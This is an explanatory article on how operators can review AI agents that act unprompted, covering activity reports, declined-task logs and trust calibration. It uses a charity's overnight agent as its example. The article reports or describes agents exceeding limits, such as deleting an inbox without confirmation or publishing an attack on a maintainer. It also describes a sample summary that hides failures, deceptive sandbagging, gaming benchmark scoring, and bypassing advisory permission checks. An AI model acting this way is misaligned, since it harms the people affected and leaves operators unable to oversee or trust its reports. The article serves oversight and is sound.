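# Reviewing the work of AI agents that act unprompted: activity reports, declined-task logs and operator trust

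## What changes when an agent acts without being asked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, it can send an email, move a calendar entry or edit a web page. Most agents wait for a request, but some start on a schedule or when a message arrives, and the person they work for learns afterward what they did. By 2026 this was an ordinary product feature. According to the makers of OpenRoutine, a tool that runs such jobs on the user's own machine, Anthropic's Claude Code Routines start on a schedule, when another program calls them or when an event occurs on the code-hosting site GitHub. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks start on a schedule or when something they monitor changes.

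An agent's operator is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for its work. (Some AI companies use the word more narrowly, for a business that builds on their model.) Operators can be hard to find. In 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's owner was unknown until someone came forward anonymously and described the episode as a social experiment.

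By the maintainer's account, the attack was an unprompted action, meaning no specific request called for it. A schedule, an event, or the agent's own judgement under a standing instruction can start such an action. The operator writes a standing instruction once, and the agent applies it on every run.

Giving an agent work on these terms is a kind of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines good delegation as a series of decisions about who does which task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability and a clear statement of roles, boundaries and intent. Accountability fits software badly, since a program cannot pay damages or lose its job. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) handles this better by separating ownership from delegation. Ownership ties the agent to the human responsible for it, and delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In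 the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses when the period ends, but Alice remains accountable for what the agent did.

Suppose a small charity has an agent that looks after its inbox, calendar and website overnight. One night the agent starts with 2 items carried over from the day before and finds 38 new ones. By morning it has done 31 of the 40, declined 4, failed at 2 and left 3 pending, meaning they are unfinished or waiting for the charity's decision. The charity is the operator, and its manager has to make sense of the night's work at nine o'clock.

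### One cycle of an unprompted agent

OpenJarvis is a real system that does roughly this job. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes it as an open-source framework for personal agents that run on the user's own device, and suggests uses such as email triage and morning briefings. One component handles routine tasks without being asked, and OpenJarvis' documentation page *proactive_agent* describes its cycle step by step.

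By default, a timer starts the agent at 5 a.m. local time every day, with a fixed one-line prompt to collect the night's data, carry out approved actions and notify the user of anything that needs approval.

It then loads a profile of the user and a file of memories, and collects the last 24 hours of data from whichever accounts the user has connected. If the computer is off one morning, a day's messages can fall outside the 24-hour window of every later run, unless someone makes up the missed run or widens the window.

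A language model then goes through the items and proposes actions. It gives each proposal a tier, which marks how weighty the action is, and a permission key, which links the proposal to the user's earlier decisions. A typical morning produces dozens of proposals. According to a comment in the source code, the usual limit on output length cut the list off in the middle, and the program reading the list then rejected it. The developers therefore raised the limit.

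The permission check immediately approves any proposed action that is in the trivial tier or that the user has told the system always to approve. It silently skips actions the user has told it always to refuse, and adds everything else to a queue of pending items. The model that proposes an action also assigns its tier, so if it underestimates how much the action matters, the action can go ahead without the human approval that would have caught the mistake.

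The agent then carries out the approved actions and sends the user a short summary that includes what it did and a numbered list of what needs a decision. The user replies with a number and "yes" or "no". Adding "always" makes the answer a rule for that pattern of action, and "yes all" approves the whole list.

If the charity's agent had followed this design, the summary would have covered at most 34 of its 40 items, the 31 done and the 3 pending. As described, the summary leaves out declined and failed items. If the manager sent an "always no" on a busy morning in March, it would still be removing items in October, and the summary would not mention it.

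### What the operator loses

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agent*, illustrate the difference between prompted and unprompted work with a single email. John writes to propose a meeting on October 9th at 3 pm at a Starbucks. A reactive agent does nothing until the user asks it to schedule the meeting. A proactive agent notices the email and offers to schedule it. (Their agent still waits for a yes. OpenJarvis, for actions in its trivial tier, does not.)

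A user who asks an agent to schedule a meeting can check the calendar entry against the person, date, time and place in the request. If the agent adds the meeting unprompted, the user has no request to compare it with. The entry may also be accurate but unwanted. For example, a manager who has been avoiding John since spring may not want a meeting with him, even if the agent got the time right.

The operator has a standing instruction, but such instructions are broad. A sample in OpenJarvis' guide *Scheduled Monitor* has the agent review recent emails every weekday at nine, flag anything urgent and summarise the rest. The result depends mostly on how the agent interprets "urgent", and nobody can tell from the instruction alone whether it did that well on a given day.

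*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of agents that act on their own initiative, distinguishes authority violations from agency losses. An agent commits an authority violation when it does something its mandate does not allow. It causes an agency loss when it stays within its mandate but serves its principal (the party it acts for) worse than it could have. An operator can look for violations by comparing actions with a list of permissions. Measuring a loss requires a standard for what the agent ought to have done, and in the paper's scheme a benchmark supplies reference values for that, such as the principal's actual condition. In everyday review, the manager has to supply the standard from memory for each unprompted action, whereas for a prompted task the request provides much of it.

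People who ask for a result notice when it doesn't arrive. When an agent acts unprompted, the operator also loses this check, because nobody is waiting for a result. The OpenJarvis guide warns that a scheduled task runs only while the scheduler is running, and that the agent also needs a working local model. OpenRoutine's comparison similarly cautions that ChatGPT may pause unattended tasks automatically. A night without activity can therefore mean that nothing needed doing or that nothing ran. A fixed daily report partly solves this, since a missing report signals a problem. It helps less with an agent triggered by events, because no one knows how many events there should have been.

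Overlooked items are the hardest part of the problem, and the mathematics in *Proactive Agent* makes it plain why. At each moment *t* the agent makes a prediction *P*, which is either a task or nothing, from the user's activities, the events it observes and the state of the environment. A variable *N* equals 1 if the user needs help and 0 if not. The score *R* is then

*R* = 1 if *P* is a task and the user accepts it, or if *P* is nothing and *N* = 0; otherwise *R* = 0.

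A wrong proposal and a wrong silence therefore count equally against the agent, but the user can see and reject only the wrong proposal. To score silences, Lu and colleagues needed people to supply *N*, so three annotators read each sequence of events and judged whether it implied any task. The best model in the study, a small one fine-tuned for the purpose, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 66.47%. Current models are far stronger, so that figure is a poor guide to how often an agent of late 2026 overlooks something. Scoring silences still requires an annotator, though, and the charity's office doesn't have one.

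The charity's totals agree, since 31 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 40 and 2 carried over + 38 new = 40. They would still agree if a donor had sent a forty-first email asking where her receipt was and the agent had mistaken it for a newsletter. The agent would not have counted that email as an item, so it would be missing from both totals. Someone would have to read the inbox to find it, which is the work the charity delegated to the agent.

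Economists have long studied this kind of exposure between people. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises the theory that delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the two parties' aims diverge and behaviour is hard to monitor. The person with formal authority, the right to decide, can also lack real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. An unprompted agent has a good deal of both, since it draws up the numbered list whose entries the manager can approve or refuse.

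These are differences of degree. A request to "tidy up the inbox" also provides little to check the agent's work against, and long prompted jobs also run unwatched. But most research on agents' reports and operators' trust uses prompted coding and web tasks, where someone has made a request and wants the result, so the findings apply only partly to the charity's night.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

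Since the manager cannot watch the agent work, she has to decide how far to trust it. The standard terms come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with autopilots, plant controllers and other automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as accepting the agent's work unchecked. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, lack of time and self-confidence. A manager who answers "yes all" because the phone is ringing is relying on the agent, whether or not she trusts it.

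An agent's trustworthiness is how capable and reliable it actually is at the whole task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Fortune that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over twenty of them (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). If the errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is about 36%. An operator who spot-checks single steps will therefore overestimate how reliable the agent is at the whole task.

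Trust calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do, which leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. When trust falls short of what the system can do, distrust leads to disuse, as with the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, described the same two errors to Goldman, saying that people either over-trust their agents and clean up afterwards or check every output and lose the time savings.

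A single overall level of trust in an agent can be right on average but wrong for every particular task and situation. Lee and See therefore ask how specific trust is, both to a particular function of the system and to a particular time or situation. The charity's agent might handle the calendar well but the website badly. The situation matters too. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had tried her agent on a test inbox for weeks and it had worked, so her trust may well have been accurate there. In her real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction and deleted everything without pausing for confirmation as she had asked.

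Lee and See describe three kinds of information an operator needs to keep trust in line with capability. Performance information covers what the automation does now and has done in the past, such as how many of last month's donor replies were correct. Process information covers how the automation works and whether that method suits the situation. For the charity, this would include the permission rules and the fact that a language model assigns the tiers. Purpose information covers why the designers built the system and whether the operator is using it as they intended. OpenJarvis is a framework for *personal* agents, so a charity that lets it publish statements on a public website has moved some way from that purpose.

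Lee and See read the research as showing that trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be volatile. A morning summary supplies mostly performance information, and the agent itself wrote it. The older research fits this situation least well, because a pilot or plant operator could look at instruments separate from the controller, and usually sat in front of them while the machine ran. Lee and See also observe that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, as it normally is with an overnight agent.

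Two well-known human weaknesses make calibration harder. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. It also includes failing to notice a problem because the system raised no alarm, which is how the donor's email would stay lost. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people whom automation has reduced to monitoring lose track of the situation, and eventually some of their skill, and do worse when they have to step in. The charity's manager faces this problem when she has to decide the 3 pending items at nine o'clock without having read the correspondence that led up to them.

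## What should a daily activity report contain?

An activity report is a periodic account for the operator of what an agent did, declined, failed at and left pending. The charity's manager reads hers at nine o'clock, hours after the agent finished, so it has to cover what she didn't see. OpenAI made an early case for such accounts in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). It argued that users notice mistakes and step in more easily when they can see an agent's actions and reasoning, and it suggested giving them a ledger of the actions. Keeping a ledger slows the agent down less than asking for approval each time, so a ledger can cover many more actions.

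Public bodies now give similar advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends checking agents' reports against system logs and logging tool use in a form people can read. It also warns that full logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covers many of the same topics. Both documents deal with agents in general, prompted or not, and offer expert advice rather than test results.

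### The fields of an entry

Eight fields cover most of what the manager needs to know about an action. The examples in the table come from one entry, in which the charity's agent thanks a donor overnight.

| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Why did the agent act now? | Donor's email, received 01:12 |
| Authority | Who allowed this, and under what rule? | Standing instruction 2: thank anyone who gives up to £500 |
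| Action | What did the agent do? | Replied with the standard thank-you letter |
| Target | To whom, or to what? | Mrs Okafor, at the address in the donor list |
| Result | How far did it get? | Sent 01:14, no rejection by 06:00 |
| Evidence | Where can the manager check? | Copy in the Sent folder |
| Reversibility | Can she undo it, and until when? | No |
| Cost | What did it use up? | 2p in model fees |

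An agent's report on prompted work can usually leave out the trigger and authority, because the operator supplied both with her request. But if the agent sends a letter to Mrs Okafor unprompted, the manager doesn't know why it went out or that she allowed it. The permission may come from an "always yes" that she gave months ago and has forgotten.

Trigger and authority need separate fields because anyone can supply a trigger. If a stranger emails the charity asking it to change a supplier's bank details and the agent does so, the email is the trigger, but it doesn't authorize the change. The manager should review entries with a trigger but a blank authority field before almost anything else.

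IMDA advises organisations to record whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user, and to keep a clear record of any authority people delegate to it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that agents may start secondary tasks or create further agents out of the operator's sight. The entry for a secondary task should list the task that led to it as the trigger, so that the manager can trace an unfamiliar action back to something she recognises.

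The system has to fill in these fields at the time of the action. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* warns that an agent asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to give a plausible but false explanation. Even the reasoning a model writes before it acts may not reflect how it reached its decision. The mail system's record that an email arrived at 01:12 is therefore better evidence of the trigger than the model's account.

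The description of the action should make sense to someone who doesn't know the software. One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. When it asks permission to run a complicated command, it adds a plain-language explanation of the command, including its side effects. For a database backup, for example, it explains that the original database will not change. The same kind of explanation would work in a report.

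Reversibility matters more in a report than in a request for approval. OpenAI's paper recommends that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval, and the manager reviews nearly all of the night's work afterwards. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails outsiders. It lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval. On a strict reading, the charity's agent shouldn't send even a thank-you letter without approval. A small office may reasonably decide this is too strict for standard letters, but its report should then mark every sent email as irreversible.

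Undoing an action can also become harder with time. As Libnanews notes in an article on checking agents' office work, restoring an old version of a shared file may wipe out changes that colleagues have made since. An entry about a website edit should therefore name the version to restore, and the manager should decide, before her colleagues start editing, whether to restore it.

The report should count the time other people spend because of the agent's actions, as well as the money those actions cost. Sending a survey to 400 supporters costs the charity almost nothing, but if each of them spends a minute on it, it takes up nearly seven hours of their time.

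### What "done" can mean

An email can be drafted, sent or delivered, and a report that calls all three "done" will mislead the manager. Libnanews suggests looking for proof in the mail system, since a confirmation before sending doesn't show that the message went out. The recipient's server may later reject even a message in the Sent folder, and the folder doesn't show whether the recipient read it. The agent can often accurately report no more than "Sent, no rejection by 06:00".

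An agent's output can also wait in a queue before it is published. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents on software projects, holds an agent's review comments and submits them together at the end. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, holding a comment does not confirm success, so any step that depends on the comment waits until the system has published it. A report should likewise list a comment as done only after it has been published.

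For other kinds of work, it is useful to distinguish between attempted, completed and verified tasks. The agent attempts a task when it calls a tool, completes it when the tool finishes without an error, and verifies it when the result passes a check. Products use "completed" more loosely. In Slant, a platform whose agents update records on contacts and households, an agent can complete a run while its actions still await approval, and Slant labels that run "Pending review". A report that counted the run as finished work would include changes that nobody had made yet.

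Action claims and outcome claims need different support. A record of the edit supports the action claim "I edited the donation page." It doesn't support the outcome claim "Supporters can now give to the winter appeal," because the page could have perfect new text and a broken payment form, so someone has to test the form.

A claim in the report needs a check that would have failed if the claim were false. Libnanews gives the example of an association that asks an agent to tidy its table of members' contributions. If the agent replaces a formula with its last result, the total may be correct today but will be wrong after the next update. Checking the formula would catch this. Similarly, checking a claim that the agent deleted no rows requires comparing the row identifiers before and after. The agent cannot check some outcomes by morning, such as whether Mrs Okafor felt properly thanked, and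 for those the report should state only what the agent did.

### The accounting check

The manager can also check the night as a whole:

carried over + new = done + declined + failed + pending

2 + 38 = 31 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 40

If the right-hand side came to 39, the agent would have taken on an item and lost it, perhaps because it crashed halfway through or because a length limit cut off its list. If the total were 41, the agent might have done a secondary task that nobody had registered, or counted one item twice, for example by listing a reply as done when it wrote the draft and as pending while the draft awaited approval. The totals don't show which item is wrong, so the manager also needs a numbered list of the items.

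The report's totals for items that arrived and items that closed must come from separate counts. A language model that writes both totals can make them agree just because it has learned that they should. Ordinary software should count the items when they arrive and again when they close.

The check should also compare each day's report with the next. If tonight's report lists 3 pending items, tomorrow's should list 3 carried over. Failed items are easier to lose, because marking an item "failed" closes it. If the manager wants another attempt, someone has to enter the task as a new item, or it will be missing from the next report.

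The totals in a report can add up even when the report contains errors. If the agent lists a failed item as done, the sum is still 40. If a donor asks for a receipt and a change of address in the same email, the agent may close the item after sending only the receipt. And if the agent mistakes a donor's email for a newsletter, it never registers the email.

A second count helps with that last case. Suppose 52 messages and calendar alerts came in overnight and 38 of them became items. The agent must have decided that the other 14 needed nothing. The manager can read 14 subject lines in under a minute, and the donor's email will be among them. She still has to recognise it, but she doesn't have to search the whole inbox.

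### A specimen report

With invented details, the charity's report might look like this:

> **Overnight report: Monday 5 October, 18:00, to Tuesday 6 October 2026, 06:00**
>
> Software recorded the times, totals and delivery results. The agent wrote the descriptions.
>
> There were 40 items, 2 carried over and 38 new. Of these, 31 are done, 4 were declined, 2 failed and 3 are pending. The agent set aside 14 other messages, which are listed in the attachment.
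>
> **Failed: 2**
>
> 1. The quarterly report to the Hartwell Trust is **due today at noon**. The agent sent it at 02:10, but the Trust's mail server rejected it at 02:11 because the file was too large.
>    - Trigger: calendar deadline
>    - Authority: instruction 4, send grant reports you have signed off
>    - Evidence: rejection notice in the inbox
>    - Next step: upload the file on the Trust's website
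> 2. The agent published the donation page for the winter appeal at 03:20. A test donation failed at 03:24, so supporters probably cannot give.
>    - Trigger: appeal start date
>    - Authority: instruction 6, publish approved pages
>    - Evidence: error message
>    - Next step: your approval to return to Monday's version
>
> **Pending: 3**
>
> 3. A donor says she paid twice and wants a £250 refund. The bank record shows two payments. A decision is needed by Thursday.
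> 4. John proposes a meeting on Friday at 15:00. The agent has not replied.
> 5. A photograph of children for the website, carried over, is missing one consent form.
>
> **Declined: 4**
>
> The agent declined two requests for donors' addresses, one unfamiliar invoice and one request to endorse a candidate. The reasons are in the log.
>
> **Done: 31**
>
> - The agent sent 19 replies to donors, which cannot be undone. None had been rejected by 06:00.
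> - It made 7 calendar changes and 5 website corrections. All were checked and can be reversed.
> - Authority: instructions 1 to 3
>
> **Cost:** £3.40 in model fees

A model with no set format to follow might have summarised the same night this way:

> Last night went smoothly. I replied to donors, kept the calendar up to date and corrected several pages on the website. I also sent the quarterly report to the Hartwell Trust well ahead of today's deadline and launched the donation page for the winter appeal. A few requests fell outside my role, and three items are ready for your input whenever it suits you.

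The agent carried out every action described in this paragraph. The quarterly report left the outbox at 02:10 and the donation page went live at 03:20. But the account of the quarterly report ends at "sent" and omits the rejection one minute later. The sentence about the donation page claims an outcome that the agent's own test had contradicted. The manager would probably learn about the first problem from the Trust, after noon, and about the second from an annoyed supporter. The paragraph also gives no totals, so she can't tell that two failures are missing.

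### Order and length

The specimen lists its two failures first, although both happened in the middle of the night and the 31 completed items make up most of the work. OpenAI's 2023 paper left open how users could pick out the actions most likely to be wrong among the many an agent takes. Ordering items by consequence avoids that problem by starting with those where a mistake would matter most. How much a mistake matters depends on the possible harm, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon the manager has to act.

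If the agent ranks the items itself, it will put anything whose importance it underestimates near the bottom. OpenJarvis has the same weakness because the model assigns its approval tiers. Rules that people set in advance are safer. Before its agent went live, Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. The charity could likewise decide that payments, public statements and same-day deadlines always come first.

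IMDA advises keeping requests for approval short and clear, without long logs or raw data, but with useful extras such as the risk or a confidence score. The same advice suits activity reports. The specimen report covers 19 replies in one line and could cover 190 the same way, as long as the full entries are a click away. However, a one-line summary hides any badly worded reply. To catch some of these, the software could show two or three randomly chosen routine entries in full each morning.

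### When nothing happened

Some agents send no message when they have nothing to report. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that a scheduled turn in the Hermes agent can end with a marker for silence, and the software then sends the user nothing. This makes sense for agents that check often. OpenClaw, another personal agent, wakes every 30 minutes by default, so a message after every check would mean 48 a day. But when silence is normal, the user cannot tell whether the agent had nothing to report or has stopped working.

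Agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows can log a completion message through an output called "no-op", short for "no operation", which GitHub describes as a transparency feature. They can report a missing tool or missing data through separate outputs, so an agent that found nothing to do leaves a different record from one that couldn't do its job.

An older model is the FIX protocol, which electronic trading systems use to exchange messages. A system that has sent nothing else for an agreed interval sends a "heartbeat". According to Kraken's *Heartbeat*, a page in the crypto exchange's documentation, this keeps the connection alive and indicates that the application is working normally. A system can also request a heartbeat at any time, and the reply must include the request's identifier to show which request it answers.

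The charity's agent should send a fixed daily report that gives the start and end of the run, the accounts the agent reached and the number of messages it read. "Nothing to do" isn't enough, because an agent that couldn't log in to the mailbox would also have found nothing. The added details let the operator distinguish a quiet night ("Read 9 messages, set aside 9, no new items") from a broken agent ("Mailbox refused login, read 0 messages, no new items").

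A heartbeat sent by the scheduler shows the manager that the scheduler is running, but not that the model did anything. Nous Research cautions that its count of scheduled turns does not prove that the model responded successfully or that any message was sent. A report written at the end of the run is better evidence, but only if someone notices when it doesn't arrive. A separate program could text the manager if no report has arrived by seven.

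### Who writes the summary

In some products, the agent supplies its own report. Dailybot's *Agent reports* describes how coding agents send a short summary, progress updates and links to their work, which Dailybot validates, stores and shows to the team. The agent has direct access to what it was trying to do, but if it wrongly concluded that a task succeeded, its report will probably repeat the mistake. Reports also stop if the agent stops calling Dailybot or its login breaks.

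MemClaw's *Agent Digests* describes a different arrangement, in which the platform has a language model write daily and weekly summaries of each agent's work. The operator can learn what the agent worked on, how much it did and how it went without reading transcripts. A separate writer is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes, though it can still misread the records or leave something out. The digests are off by default. Before the first scheduled run, a request for them returns an empty list with no generation time, which the documentation calls "an empty state, not an error". A manager who saw only the empty list could easily think the agent had done little that day.

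Slant relies mainly on records that the platform keeps. For each run, it logs the trigger, the start time, the records involved, the actions and, where applicable, the state before and after. It also shows a trace of the agent's reasoning. This covers much of the table above, although the documentation lists no separate field for authority. Slant provides a run history rather than a morning report, so the manager would have to open the runs to work out which ones matter.

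The OpenJarvis documentation doesn't specify whether the model or fixed code writes the morning summary. This affects how carefully an operator needs to check it. Fixed code can miscount if it has a bug, but it won't describe a rejected email as a success to make a sentence read better, as a model might.

Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent has read-only access and declares the operations it wants in a structured form, and separate code with the necessary permissions carries them out. That code can record what happened, whatever the agent writes about it. The charity could divide its report in the same way, with software filling in the triggers, times, totals and delivery results, and the model explaining in plain language what each item was about. The line at the top of the specimen is there so that the manager knows which parts came from the software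 and which from the model.

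## How should an agent record what it declined or left pending?

The specimen report gave the night's 4 declines one line and left the reasons to the log. A declined-task log is a record of tasks or actions that the agent considered and did not carry out, with the reason for each. On the following night, the charity's agent declined another 4 items:

- A supporter asked for a £900 refund on a gala table. The agent may prepare refunds of up to £500 for the manager to approve, and larger ones go to the treasurer.
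- A man who gave his name only as Peter asked for Mrs Okafor's home address, so that he could send her flowers.
- The agent's calendar included the October newsletter, but a volunteer had already sent it that afternoon.
- A supplier emailed a spreadsheet, and the charity's security software stopped the agent from opening it.

If the report gives only the number 4, the manager can't see that these items need different responses. She has to forward the refund request, may want to warn Mrs Okafor, and should ask the supplier whether he really sent a spreadsheet. The newsletter probably needs no action.

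### Reasons for not acting

| Reason | Example | What the manager should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refused on principle | Peter's request for an address | Check that she agrees, and consider telling Mrs Okafor |
| Outside authority | The £900 refund | Forward it to someone who can decide |
| Blocked by a rule | The spreadsheet | Find a permitted route, or change the rule |
| Infeasible | Booking a hall that has closed | Change or cancel the task |
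| Judged not worthwhile | The duplicate newsletter | Check the fact behind the judgement |
| Awaiting approval | John's proposed meeting | Answer yes or no |

An item that awaits approval stays open. The other reasons close the item, at least as far as the agent is concerned.

The reason for declining the same request can differ depending on how the charity set up its agent. The agent refused on principle if the language model itself judged that giving out Mrs Okafor's address would be wrong, but a rule blocked it if the software prevents the agent from sending any donor's address to outsiders. The rule will also stop the next such request, whereas the model might comply if someone gives a more convincing story. A manager who sees a refusal on principle for something that should never happen should therefore ask for a rule against it.

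Items that the agent judged not worthwhile deserve a closer look than their importance suggests, because no rule or limit required the agent to decline them. Suppose the volunteer had sent the newsletter only to herself as a test. The agent would have cancelled it for every supporter, and the log would have shown what looked like a sensible decision to avoid a duplicate. If the entry gives the number of recipients, the manager can quickly spot the mistake.

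Requiring explicit reasons also makes it harder for an agent to be rewarded for giving up early. WebArena Verified, a benchmark that tests agents on web tasks, includes some that are impossible. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* explains that the original scoring could reward an agent for answering "N/A" after barely exploring the website. The agent must now choose a specific status, such as "not found", "permission denied" or "action not allowed", and it scores only if that status exactly matches the expected one. With *M* plausible statuses, a blind guess is right about 1 time in *M*.

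The charity can use WebArena Verified's codes but can't copy its scoring, because the benchmark's designers know why each task is impossible, while the manager could discover that "not found" was wrong only by finding the record herself. The codes still let her sort the log and notice that permission denials have jumped from 2 a week to 20. Where ordinary software made the decision, as when security software blocks a file, that software should also enter the code, instead of the agent choosing it on its own assessment as in WebArena Verified.

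An office would also need its own codes, because none of ServiceNow's five example codes fits a duplicate newsletter. One of them, "unknown error", could easily become an uninformative default like "N/A".

### Which inactions belong in the log

An agent that only answers requests can decline only what someone has asked for, but an unprompted agent has no such limit, so no log could list everything it didn't do. On the same night, for example, the charity's agent also didn't phone the bank or redesign the logo.

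A workable rule is to log a decline only if the software had registered a task or a permission check had made a decision. All 4 declines qualify because each began as a registered task. OpenJarvis silently skips actions that the user has answered with "always no", but these skips would qualify too, because applying that answer is a permission decision. If they were logged, the manager could see how many actions the agent skipped last week because of an answer she gave in March.

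This rule leaves out things the agent noticed but didn't report. In *Your AI Agent Has a Rejection Log. Here's Why It Matters*, Lamm proposes a log of these. In his example, a support agent resetting a customer's password notices that the company has overcharged her by $47. It doesn't mention the error because her question was about something else. If the agent logs what it withheld and why, a weekly review may reveal that the company has overcharged everyone who changed to a cheaper plan.

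Lamm is a developer presenting his own template, without test results. The example still shows a real gap, but his solution brings back the original difficulty. An agent reading an inbox notices many things, and it would have to choose which of its omissions to record. The charity could instead decide in advance that certain observations, such as any sign that someone has paid the wrong amount, always become items. The agent would then have to deal with the overcharge, decline it or leave it pending, and the accounting check would cover it.

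That check counts items, but the log may also contain denied actions, and the number of denials often differs from the number of declined items. If the agent tried three times to open the spreadsheet, the log holds three denials for one declined item. The agent may also complete an item despite a denial, for example by sending a thank-you letter after a permission check stopped it from copying in a trustee. The log should therefore record each denial with the number of the item it belongs to.

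### Recording decisions as well as actions

An action log is the record of an agent's tool calls, written by the software around the agent. If a permission check blocks a payment before the payment tool runs, a log that records only completed actions will look the same as if the agent had never tried to pay.

B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, proposes recording the decision instead. The component that grants or refuses permission would sign a record of each decision as it makes it, keeping refusals as carefully as approvals. This leaves a record even when no action follows. Suppose the manager approves a £200 refund on Monday and the donor still has no money on Thursday. The action log shows no payment, which could have several explanations. From the decision record, she can tell that someone gave permission and that the fault came later.

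A record of a denial proves that the action didn't happen only if the agent can't get around the permission check. In what B calls a fail-closed system, the component that decides also enforces, so the agent has no other way to act. In an advisory system, the check gives a verdict, but the agent can act anyway. For example, if the charity's agent holds the mailbox password itself, a "no" from a separate program doesn't stop it from sending an email. According to B, every record should state which arrangement applies, because readers will otherwise assume the system is fail-closed.

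An approval for £200 and a payment of £200 match even if someone approved the payment the day after it went out. B distinguishes correspondence, where two records agree on what happened, from precedence, where the evidence establishes which came first. To establish precedence, the permission check can create an unpredictable single-use code when it approves a payment, and the bank can refuse any payment without that code. The payment then cannot have come before the approval. The code also needs an expiry date, or a forgotten approval from last year would still work.

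B acknowledges that decision records cover only systems that ask for permission. The agent mistook the donor's email for a newsletter, so the email never reached a permission check and there was no decision to record.

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) instead addresses how a vendor can show outsiders that its safeguards work. The vendor runs a published set of attacks against fresh, isolated copies of its system. It then signs a "refusal digest" containing the exact error message each attack received and a complete record of events in which the forbidden action does not appear. If an attack gets through, the digest records an "unexpected pass". Each test run uses a new seed, a number from which the software derives identifiers and the order of some steps, so the vendor can't present an old run as a new one.

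A refusal digest covers only staged attacks, so it wouldn't contain Peter's email. In the current format, the vendor also tests its own software, and nothing shows that the version it tested is the one customers use. But the charity could easily copy the idea by having a friend write in each month to ask for a donor's address.

Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed, and they expire in early 2027 unless renewed. B draws on experience with a working authorization system and on mailing-list discussions, but gives no figures for the claim that denials are the records people most often need and least often keep. The argument that an action log can't show a denial doesn't depend on such figures.

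### Open refusal and silently doing less

Suppose an agent has a standing instruction to write each month to 200 supporters who have stopped giving, and it considers this month's letter manipulative. It could decline and give the reason. Or it could write a deliberately weak letter, or send the letter to only 40 people, and report the appeal as done. The manager can argue with an open refusal, but she probably won't notice a weak letter, and the log won't show the refusal because the agent never recorded a decision to decline.

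*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them, including how they should decline to help. The blogger thezvi quotes the relevant passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, rather than "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately doing worse work and passing it off as its best. Claude may keep its reasons to itself when that seems prudent, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation".

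An overnight agent often has no conversation in which to object, so an entry in the log is the nearest equivalent. The passage's permission to withhold reasons suits a log less well, because the manager couldn't tell from a bare "declined" which row of the table applied. Her standing instruction should ask for a reason every time.

She also can't predict everything Claude will decline. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement in its models to giving them strict rules, and accepts that this makes their behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Over a few months, the log would show her which kinds of task the model declines.

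OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026. One reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions run out. Unprompted agents often need such judgement. Under the new text, honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that a revision that August had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

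According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October text also adds a section under which the model should make its actions legible and flag disagreements with decisions. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If the reluctant letter-writer thinks the appeal is a mistake, it should tell the manager and leave the choice to her. The text also bars a model from getting round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An operator can look for this in the log, where a denial followed by the same action through another agent should stand out.

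Anthropic's passage gives the model more freedom to keep its reasons private, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on voicing disagreement. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not always behave that way.

### What the log costs

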